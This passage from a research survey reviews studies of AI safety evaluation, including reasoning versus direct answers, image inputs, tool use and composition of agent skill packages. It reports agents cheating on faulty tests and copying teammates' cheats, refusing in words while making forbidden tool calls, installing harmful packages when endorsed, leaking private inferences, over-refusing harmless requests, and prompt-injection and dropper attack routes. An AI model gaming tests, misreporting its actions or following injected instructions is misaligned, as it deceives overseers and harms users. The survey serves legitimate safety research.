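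The near-zero gap in frontier models also comes from tests that used translated prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that prompts adapted to local culture exposed failures in leading open models that translated prompts had missed. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the models it examined, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the representation of harm in English. This evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the weak connection causes the failures.

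Safety also seems to extend across subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others, and they infer that a shared mechanism produces most refusals. If so, training on one subject would partly cover the rest. But the same pattern would appear if careful developers trained their models on every subject while careless ones covered only a few. The pattern was also much weaker on a second set of prompts.

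### Direct answers and long reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that answers directly has to start refusing in its first few words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that a reasoning model can settle on a refusal anywhere in the chain, so findings about direct answers do not automatically apply to reasoning models. For some prompts, the same model refused after one opening sentence in its reasoning and complied after another with a similar meaning.

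Some models let the user turn reasoning off, which gives a good baseline because the weights and the requests stay the same. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model derived from it, as in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), also picks up the effects of the extra training. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests with reasoning on and off. Anthropic did the same for four Claude models with 70,000 generated requests in English, many of which hid their harmful purpose. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

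| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% |

The Qwen and Claude rows come from different requests and judges, so only the comparison within each row means much. Reasoning made all three Qwen models worse. It nearly doubled the failure rate of Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, but lowered it for both Opus models.

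Reasoning seems to have improved Sonnet 4.5's judgement. On a matching set of difficult but harmless requests, the model refused 11.69% with reasoning off and 5.32% with it on, while its handling of harmful requests hardly changed. If reasoning had only made the model more willing to help, the model would have complied with more harmful requests too.

Other studies of Qwen3 disagree about whether reasoning makes a model more or less safe. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models less safe but the mid-sized ones safer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), reasoning changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The table covers the same two Qwen models, so its results probably differ because of the choice of requests and judges. A developer therefore can't assume that reasoning helps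 or harms safety, and has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of request.

Reasoning also lets a model infer a harmful purpose that nobody has stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text for the model to put together. Two versions of a small reasoning model, each with extra safety training, refused every harmful request they could find stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. The extra training also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and to 36.4% in the other, so much of the apparent gain in safety may have been a general reluctance to answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) raises a similar concern about current defences. It also finds that models often settle the safety decision early in their reasoning,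 in which case much of the later reasoning only justifies it.

Users can no longer make the comparison on some newer models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 is available only with reasoning on, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Text and images

An image can contain a harmful request that the user would otherwise have typed. A harmless image and harmless text can also mean something harmful when combined. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by whether the text, the image and their joint meaning are safe.

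A model with consistent safety training should judge a request it reads in an image as it would judge the same request typed by a user. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes a task that tests this. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images, and reports that it generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of progress, but it compares two models rather than text with images, so it does not show how large the gap between text and images is in either model.

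The clearest figures concern safety filters, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. *SingGuard* (2026) tested filters on pictures without any text and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. LlamaGuard3-Vision, which the paper counts among the otherwise strong filters trained mainly on text, scored 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. The paper's new filter, whose training included a balanced set of images, averaged 0.91 across the image tests. Some of the difference may reflect policy, since a filter's developers may not want it to flag every photograph of a gun.

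#### Harmless parts with a harmful meaning

Suppose somebody posts a photograph of a funeral with the caption "Best day of the year". The photograph and caption are each harmless alone, but posting them together mocks the dead. The same caption on a wedding photograph would be kind. This is a two-way interaction in the sense used earlier, but between inputs rather than capabilities.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., 2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark of such pairs. It includes harmless counterparts of the harmful pairs, much like the wedding photograph. A model that flags every caption of this kind would do well on the harmful pairs but badly on their counterparts. A text-only baseline would be of little use here, because a model that sees only the caption has nothing to refuse. MuPHI also contains written explanations of the harm, because a model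 can give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

A model may fail on these pairs because it didn't understand their joint meaning, rather than because its safety training failed. To check, a tester could ask the model what the pair implies, and separately give it the same meaning in plain words. If the model explains the pair correctly and refuses the plain version, but still helps with the pair, its caution about text has not carried over to the pair. If it can't explain the pair, it needs better understanding before safety training can help.

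Training a model on the combined meaning of several inputs can work. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a moderation model trained on groups of images that are harmless separately but imply something harmful together. Its overall accuracy on safe and unsafe groups was 91.11%. Its errors include inferring harmful meanings from harmless groups. Part of the data came from a controlled generation process, so real social media posts may be harder to classify.

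Some newer models, called unified multimodal models, can produce images as well as read them, which gives them more ways to combine harmless parts into something harmful. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) presents a benchmark for these models. Its tasks include harmful edits to a harmless picture and questions about a picture that are harmful only in combination with it. *UnifiedAttack* (2026) focuses on outputs where a picture makes the accompanying text more harmful, for instance by making instructions easier to follow. To select suitable requests before the test, a language model predicts whether a picture would add harm to each one. Measuring the interaction would also require scoring the generated text with and without its picture.

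Images can make a model too cautious as well. Early in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts in one category. The company traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training. This excess caution would have scored well on a test of only harmful requests.

### Refusing in conversation and refusing to act

A chatbot does harm mainly through what it writes, but an agent can also transfer money or open a patient's records. Most safety training teaches models to refuse in words. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these refusals carry over to actions.

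Each harmful request came in three forms: as plain conversation, with tools available, and with tools and more pressure in the wording. Each of five open models received 384 of these sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. A fixed program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or proceeding without a required approval.

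The table compares the conversation with the ordinary tool version. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in conversation | Unsafe call, requests not refused in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
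| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in conversation, but sometimes the difference was small. Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused, compared with 54% of all requests. False alarms can't explain these rates, because the program flagged at most 3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

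The study gives fairly strong evidence that a model's refusal in conversation is a poor predictor of what it will do with tools on the same request. The evidence that tools raise the overall rate of harm is weaker. The main measure counts requests that went from a refusal to an unsafe call and ignores changes in the other direction, so the results do not show that tools made all five models less safe. Mistral failed to refuse over half of the requests in conversation but made unsafe calls on only 35%, though the two figures are not fully comparable because a model with tools may also write something harmful without calling any of them.

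Command R7B's low rate of unsafe calls is not a sign of caution either, because it uses tools less often in general. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Training it to use tools more readily might raise its rate of unsafe calls even if its caution about harm did not change.

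Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. In each model, they found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation. Activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe tool call. When one safe run was compared with one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the weaker activity 76–86% of the time.

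The researchers then restored the activity to its level in conversation. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by making the model stop calling tools rather than make safer calls. Weakened refusal is therefore only part of the explanation. A plain safety reminder in the model's standing instructions sometimes did more. It cut the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

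#### Refusals for lack of tools

A model without tools may decline to transfer money because it can't. If it later makes the transfer with a tool, its treatment of harm has not changed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools. Gupta and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving tools out of the conversational versions, but the tool versions named particular tools, so some of the gap between the two versions may come from the wording.

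#### Larger and newer models

The five open models in that study are much weaker than the best current ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. A person who read only the final message in those runs would have thought the model had declined. Because the words and the calls come from the same run, the measure shows that they disagreed, but not that the model would have been safer in an ordinary conversation.

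Developers now report separate results for conversation and for agents. In conversation without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. The same underlying model refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.71% when operating a computer. Anthropic used different requests in each test, and the coding test included a system prompt, so these results alone don't show that safety weakens as the model gains power to act. In conversation, adding the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product raised the harmless rate to 99.53%, a larger change than the difference between the conversation and coding results.

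The figures for Claude Opus 5 are more informative, because Anthropic ran its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same tests. The refusal rate for malicious computer use rose from 81.70% for Opus 4.8 to 93.75% for Opus 5, mostly on tasks that involved gathering information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The rate of harmless responses in conversation fell from 97.46% to 96.34%. Someone who looked only at the conversational score would conclude that Opus 5 was slightly less safe and miss its much larger improvement in refusing malicious computer use.

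## What happens when individually safe tools and skills can call each other?

A developer can test an agent with a fixed set of tools, but users often add more. Many install *skill packages*, bundles of instructions and code that give an agent new capabilities. Different people write these packages, much as different teams wrote telephone features, and security scanners mostly examine each package separately.

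Suppose the user of the office assistant installs one package that reads files and another that sends data over the network. A scanner has a simple rule against leaks, which is to reject anything that can do both. If Cap(X) is the set of capabilities that X has, the rule rejects X when

{file reading, network sending} ⊆ Cap(X).

The first package can only read files and the second can only send data, so both pass. But the assistant can use every installed package, so it has their combined capabilities, which would fail the same rule. The scanner could catch this by applying that rule to the whole installed set.

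The rule is cautious, because the salary leak also depended on a web page with hidden instructions. An assistant that can read files and send data may be safe if no hostile text ever reaches it.

### Pairs of packages in a public registry

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied rules of this kind to 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public registry. Its framework, SkillReact, labels each package with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials and starting other programs. It then checks for ten forbidden combinations.

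Of the 1,520 packages, 869 contained a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%. The most common combination, file reading with network sending, appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs.

The scanner finds capabilities by searching a package's code and documentation for text patterns. A web address in the documentation can therefore count as sending data over the network, and a sentence like "no API keys needed" can count as access to credentials. On a sample of 50 packages, the scanner's labels agreed with a language model's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

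To estimate how many of the dangers were real, the researchers checked a sample of *hits*. A hit is one match between a pair of packages and a forbidden combination. Some pairs match several combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. The researchers drew 20 hits for each of the ten combinations and used two language models to assess each hit before a human auditor made the final decision. A hit counted as real if the packages actually had the relevant capabilities and the harm was plausible.

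The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. Some combinations are much more common than others, and after weighting for this, an estimated 18.2% of all hits are real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

This second percentage is the study's finding, because the first depends heavily on how the scanner works. A scanner that matched more text by mistake could have flagged more pairs in the same packages. The 18.2% has weaknesses too. The pairing of file reading with network sending accounts for 43% of all hits, but only two of its 20 sampled hits were real, so one more real hit in that sample would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points. The auditor also saw the two models' opinions before deciding, and never overruled them on the 159 hits where they agreed.

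#### From hits to pairs

If 18.2% of the 78,878 hits are real, there are about 14,400 real hits. Every risky pair has at least one, so at most 14,400 pairs are risky, or 6.8% of all pairs. Wang and colleagues also give a point estimate:

0.182 × 22.25% ≈ 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs.

This assumes that a flagged pair is as likely to be risky as a hit is to be real. The assumption fails if real hits are concentrated in pairs that match several combinations. For example, a pair that truly combines credentials, file reading and network sending produces three real hits but is only one risky pair, so the true share could be below 4.05%.

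A user who installs ten packages drawn at random from the 651 has 45 pairs, and about 1.8 of them would be risky on average if the estimate is right. But users don't choose packages at random, and the estimate weights every possible pair equally, whether or not anybody installs both packages.

SkillReact can't show how often a danger requires three packages. Three of its forbidden combinations contain three capabilities, but each includes a forbidden pair. Every minimal unsafe set is therefore a pair, so any group of packages that passes every pairwise check also passes as a whole.

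*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines an attack that needs one tool to take in outside text, one to reach private data and one to send data out, the same three roles as in the salary leak. It covers 1,360 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Of these servers, 370 had at least one tool that could fill one of these roles, but only two had tools for all three. A scanner that looked for complete attacks within single servers would therefore clear almost all of them.

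### What models do with a dangerous pair

An agent that can carry out an attack will not necessarily do so. Wang and colleagues tested this with a combination called a *dropper*, which lets an agent download a program and run it. They put the text of real packages into the models' standing instructions and directly asked each model, in nine trials, to download a program and run it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine trials and refused in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The researchers also gave the request to six models from other companies, without tools, and scored their written answers. Three complied fully in every trial, while Qwen3.7-max complied fully in only one.

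These results don't show whether the pair of packages had any influence. To test that, the researchers gave the six models from other companies the same request and changed only the packages.

| Packages installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First package of the dropper pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second package of the dropper pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
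| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no packages. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each row has only 18 trials, but there is no sign that the dangerous pair made the models more willing to comply.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a combination determines what an agent can reach, while the model decides what it does. The distinction is useful, but the control tests only the second claim. The six models had no tools in any of the five conditions, so installing a package never gave them a new ability. The Claude models could run commands in every trial, whichever packages they had read about. Testing the claim about reach would require comparing an agent that lacks an ability with the same agent after a package supplies it.

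The user in these trials also asked openly for the dangerous action, whereas the request in the salary leak came from a stranger's web page. Wang and colleagues tested hidden instructions in a separate batch of 27 trials, and none led to a forbidden tool call.

If only the model's judgement prevents an attack, the same packages can be safe with one model and unsafe with another. A company that tested its assistant with Sonnet 4.6 and later switched to the cheaper Haiku 4.5 would have to test again, even if the packages had not changed.

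### When one package's output affects the next decision

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SCR-Bench, a three-part set of simulated environments for comparing packages running alone with packages running together.

The capability part has 150 cases, each pairing a package that can only look things up with one that can act, such as by changing access permissions. Across nine models, the harmful outcome occurred in none of the runs with the lookup package alone and in 1.4% of runs with the action package alone. With both packages and a neutrally worded task, it occurred in 33.6% of runs.

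This contrast is partly a result of the scoring, which counted a run as harmful only if the second package acted on the same target the first had found. That is hardly possible when either package is missing. But the scoring did not guarantee the 33.6% rate, since every model could have declined to act. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

The trust part tests whether an agent will install a harmful package. Without an endorsement, five models installed it in an average of 1.1% of trials. After a review package endorsed it, the average was 83.9%.

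In the authorisation part, an agent decides whether to approve a risky request. Ten models approved 15.7% of such requests when the background material was unrelated, and 34.0% when another package had given a favourable opinion but not formal approval.

The table shows the five models that took all three parts.

| Model | Harmful outcome with both packages | Harmful installation, without and with endorsement | Risky approval, without and with advice |
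|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% → 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% → 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 0.0% → 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 5.5% → 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 0.0% → 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 completely resisted the capability combinations but installed the harmful package in all 401 trials with an endorsement. A model's caution about one form of combination therefore does not reliably predict its caution about another.

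These results seem to conflict with SkillReact's control, in which extra packages did not make models more compliant. The likely explanation is that the packages in SkillReact were descriptions in the prompt with little bearing on the request, while in SCR-Bench a package ran first and returned a judgement on the action the model was considering. A package can therefore change what a model does, as well as what it can reach, when the model treats the package's output as evidence.

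Some of the SCR-Bench results are weaker evidence about combinations than they first appear. A review package that endorses a harmful one has arguably failed at its job, so a test of its accuracy might have caught the problem without any combination. In the authorisation part, much of the rise in approvals seems to come from relevant context in general. Ordinary background about the request raised approvals to 27.0% with no advisory package involved. On 52 cases that met a stricter standard, such background raised the rate from 14.6% to 35.1%, whereas a package that reported plain findings raised it only to 18.4%.

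### Good instructions and bad requests

A harmless package can also make an agent less safe by explaining how to do something well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, using skills that were written procedures for legitimate tasks. For each request, the system supplied the three most relevant skills. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With general instructions for household tasks, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

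The researchers ran five models on three sets of tasks, covering online services, computer use and household work. The skills raised the success rate on legitimate tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. On harmful requests, they raised the share of runs with at least one unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose for every model on every set of tasks.

Qwen3-30B acted safely on 151 harmful requests without skills, but took an unsafe action on 50 of them when given skills. Only 11 of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills became safe with them. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never completed the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed those runs.

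Procedures written by experts had much the same effect as those the system had distilled from its own successful runs. A hundred rounds of revising the skills, guided only by results on legitimate tasks, raised success on those tasks by a further 9.6 points, but also raised unsafe runs by a further 4.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the text that the agent received. With skills drawn at random, 43.4% of runs were unsafe, almost the same as with no skills. With unrelated descriptive text of equal length, 39.1% were unsafe, four points lower than with no added text.

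This helps reconcile the study with SkillReact. In both experiments, material mostly unrelated to the request left compliance unchanged or lowered it. The dropper pair included a notes program and a calendar utility, which a scanner would label with the right capabilities but which probably contained little advice on downloading and running a script. Relevant instructions had a different effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but SkillReact's control did not test them.

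The step-by-step procedures in the skills seem to matter most. When the researchers removed them and kept the descriptions, Qwen3-30B's rate of unsafe runs on household tasks fell from 86.7% to 67.3%, slightly below its rate without any skills. The rate also fell on the other two sets.

It is unclear whether the skills make agents more willing to do harm or only better at it. An agent that tries to carry out a harmful request but uses its tools wrongly may never complete an unsafe action, and good instructions would remove that accidental protection. The microwave example shows that willingness can change, but the averages don't separate the two effects. With either effect, safety results obtained without skills are too optimistic. Checking each action before it ran greatly reduced the unsafe runs but also hindered legitimate work somewhat.

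### Combinations in ordinary work

These experiments used risky packages or harmful requests, while Spera examined how often tools depend on one another in ordinary use. The 900 records of tool use mentioned earlier came from the public collections ToolBench and TaskBench. Conjunctive dependencies, in which one step needs several capabilities together, appeared in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench).

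This figure counts opportunities for capabilities to combine. The count used no list of forbidden outcomes, so it would include the price optimisation in the Paris example as well as the salary leak. Spera says the result does not show that any safety incident occurred. The result does show that many real runs fall outside the simple case in which every rule has one premise.

The figure is also provisional. An automatic procedure inferred the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of the records agreed well with each other, but Spera did not measure how many dependencies the procedure missed or wrongly added. The paper describes a repeat on two more collections, but those results were pending.

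#### A leak without an attacker

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, describe how an ordinary combination can do harm when nobody intends it. A user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The assistant consults four tools:

1. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge.
2. The calendar has a matching lunch with somebody called Jason M.
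3. The contact list says that Jason M. is a recruiter at a competitor.
4. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid.

The assistant infers that the user may be looking for another job, and says so in the report. Every tool returned accurate information, and no single result would have supported the conclusion. A filter that blocked private facts at each tool would have blocked little, since a restaurant bill belongs in an expense report.

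The researchers built 1,000 cases like this one. In each, a sensitive conclusion follows from two to five tool results combined, but from none of them alone. The agent has to see all of those results to complete the task, but the task never requires the conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Three different warnings in the prompt helped only a little.

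The 88.6% shows that models seldom withheld a conclusion they could draw. It doesn't measure how often real assistants leak, because the cases are artificial and the researchers designed every one to make the inference possible. A similar leak can happen when the information is spread across several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies an adversary that questions agents in turn and works out a private fact that none of them holds. The adversary starts with a correct plan for its questions, so the results approximate an upper limit on the leakage.

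### When extra components lower performance

Combining components can also make an agent worse at its job. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five common additions to a language model: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work.

On questions that require looking up several facts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs. On school maths problems, accuracy was 43% with three components and 24% with all five. Using all five seems to hurt stronger models less. The best subset beat the full set by 32% for the 8B model and by 19% for a 70B version of Llama, with almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5.

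Liu measured task scores, not safety, but the results bear on how well separate tests can predict how a combination performs. On the look-up questions, a formula that added up a fixed contribution from each component explained 92% of the variation between the 32 subsets. Adding terms for pairs made its predictions worse, probably because 32 scores are too few to estimate so many terms. In this experiment, a component's effect was mostly the same whichever other components were present.

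There were apparent exceptions. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.07, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.09. These figures come from a single run, and none of the largest reversals was statistically significant by itself.

Liu also argues that a developer who added one component at a time would stop too early on the maths problems, because every addition to tool use lowers the score. The paper's table contradicts this. Adding reflection raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result. Step-by-step testing would have worked in that case, although additive effects would be less reassuring for safety, as in the refusal margin example.

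### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

The parts combined so far have been tools, packages and components within one agent, but agents can also work in teams, where each reads what the others produce. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. One failure they list is conformity, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

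*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures one version of this in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems that included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

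Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the record, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's 44% is high partly because of a sentence telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence.

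The label also mattered, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But an agent that sees a rejected cheat can still learn a method that passes the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled and 82% when it was labeled "accepted" in the record. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

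The agents in these teams gained no new capabilities, and their weights never changed. The result for lone agents depended on the unstated assumption that they would not see other agents' cheats. The record is a file that passes between agents, so an engineer can read it, remove entries, or rerun the test with a cheat already in it.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Most experiments used Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates'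 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

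## Do the known types of feature interaction fit AI models?

The failures so far include three tools that together leaked salaries, some merged models that refused less often than their base models, and agents that copied one another's cheats. Telephone engineers faced similarly varied problems and sorted feature interactions into types so that anyone adding a feature would know what to look for. Later researchers extended the lists to email, smart homes and other software.

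### Sorting by cause

Cameron and colleagues sorted telephone interactions by cause in the early 1990s. Nhlabatsi and colleagues summarise the causes that a developer could find by reading the features' requirements: overlapping triggers, inconsistent requirements, conflicting goals, broken assumptions and contention for a resource. For example, call waiting and call forwarding have overlapping triggers because a call to a busy line starts both. A developer can use this list early in a project, before building the features.

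The salary leak belongs under broken assumptions, because the message tool no longer received only the user's own text. Jourdan's *Software Security Vulnerabilities Seen As Feature Interactions* describes older attacks on websites in similar terms. These attacks need one application that passes on what users type and another that accepts instructions as input. Jourdan notes that most applications accept only values for the instructions they already contain. But a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction, so every tool that fetches outside text creates the conditions for such an attack.

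Blair, Blair and colleagues (2001), in *'Feature' Interactions Outside a Telecom Domain*, use a coarser division from earlier work, in which either the features' requirements are incompatible or a feature behaves differently when others are present. In one of their examples, a mobile device's battery is low, so its power manager requests that applications stop using the network. Its network manager then detects the unused bandwidth and offers it to the applications again.

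### Sorting by size and visibility

Apel and colleagues classify interactions by visibility as well as by order (the number of features minus one). An external interaction is visible in the program's behaviour, such as when it sends an encrypted message in plain text or slows down. An internal interaction is visible only to someone who inspects the program, such as in extra code that two features need to work together or in data that passes between them. The order determines how large a combination testers have to try, and the visibility determines whether they can find the interaction by analysing the code or have to run the program.

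The researchers counted a different kind of interaction in each of four programs. In Linux, they counted blocks of code that depend on several options at once, and the order of these interactions reached 33. Interactions that a user could notice seldom had a high order. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who can test only small combinations, but the programs were mature, and their developers may already have removed many interactions.

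Analyzing a program's internal interactions can sometimes rule out a leak. If it shows that no data passes from an office program's contact list to its messaging feature, private contacts can't leave by that route. This analysis would achieve little for the office assistant, because all its tools return their results to the same model, and any result may influence any later call.

### Sorting by type

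The most detailed scheme comes from Shehata, Eberlein and Fapojuwo (2007), in *A taxonomy for identifying requirement interactions in software systems*. It has 29 types, each with a detection rule that a non-expert can apply. Two behaviours R₁ and R₂ interact by non-determinism, for instance, if

trigger(R₁) = trigger(R₂), start(R₁) = start(R₂) and next(R₁) ≠ next(R₂),

where "start" is the state in which the behaviour can begin and "next" is the state it leads to.

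Nine of the types concern two triggered behaviours. Nhlabatsi and colleagues merge the near-duplicates among them and arrive at five, which are easiest to see in an automated house:

- Non-determinism: one event calls for two incompatible actions. When the television comes on, one rule sets the volume to 35% and another sets it to the last level used.
- Negative impact: both actions happen, but one weakens the other. A ventilation feature opens the windows while the heating tries to keep the room at 25 °C.
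- Invocation order: the result depends on which action comes first. A door that closes and then locks is secure, but if the bolt comes out first, the door can't close.
- Bypass: one feature puts the system into a state in which the other cannot do its job. A power-saving feature cuts off the burglar alarm's siren because it uses too much electricity.
- Infinite looping: each feature triggers the other. A cooling feature opens the windows and starts a fan, the burglar alarm detects movement and shuts the windows, and the room heats up again.

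### Five types and five AI cases

Most of the AI cases that match these types come from one study of skill packages. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with 312 pairs of packages that do the same job. They treated one package in each pair as the original and the other as an addition. Before any run, they listed requirements of the original that a competent model would not usually meet without it.

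Adding the similar package lowered the share of runs that used the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated package. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so a test of task completion would have missed the loss, but the share of requirements they met among those found only in the original fell by 5.6 points. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) covers the related case where the agent has both packages' full instructions in its context.

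| Type | AI case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | Two packages can save a coding agent's progress. One forbids committing the work to the project's version history, and the other commits it. | Yan and colleagues |
| Negative impact | An agent reads two packages and leaves out parts of what they ask for, mostly parts that conflict with nothing. | *One Skill Takes Over* |
| Invocation order | An agent that opens the added package first meets fewer of the original's requirements. | Yan and colleagues |
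| Bypass | A user's personal package hides the project's package of the same name. | Yan and colleagues |
| Infinite looping | One package updates a German manual whenever the English one changes, and another does the reverse. | Constructed |

The non-determinism case fits well, since the same request matches both packages and their results are incompatible. With only the original installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a note and committed nothing. With both installed, it committed the work and didn't mention which package it had used. In about 11% of comparisons across the study, repeated runs of the same setup differed in whether the agent used the original. Competition between packages can't explain all of that variation, because agents ignored the original in 30.3% of runs even when no competing package was installed.

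The negative impact type fits AI models less closely. Nhlabatsi and colleagues define it by effects that are inconsistent with each other, but most of what the agents lost in *One Skill Takes Over* did not conflict with anything. An engineer who compared the two packages line by line for contradictions would miss most of the losses.

The order case is also weaker than it looks, because much of the harm probably comes from the model never opening the original package, which is closer to bypass. The same model met 9.4 points fewer of the requirements specific to the original when it opened the added package first than when it opened the original first. But the loss was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, which often reads both packages. The order in which Claude Code listed the packages made almost no difference.

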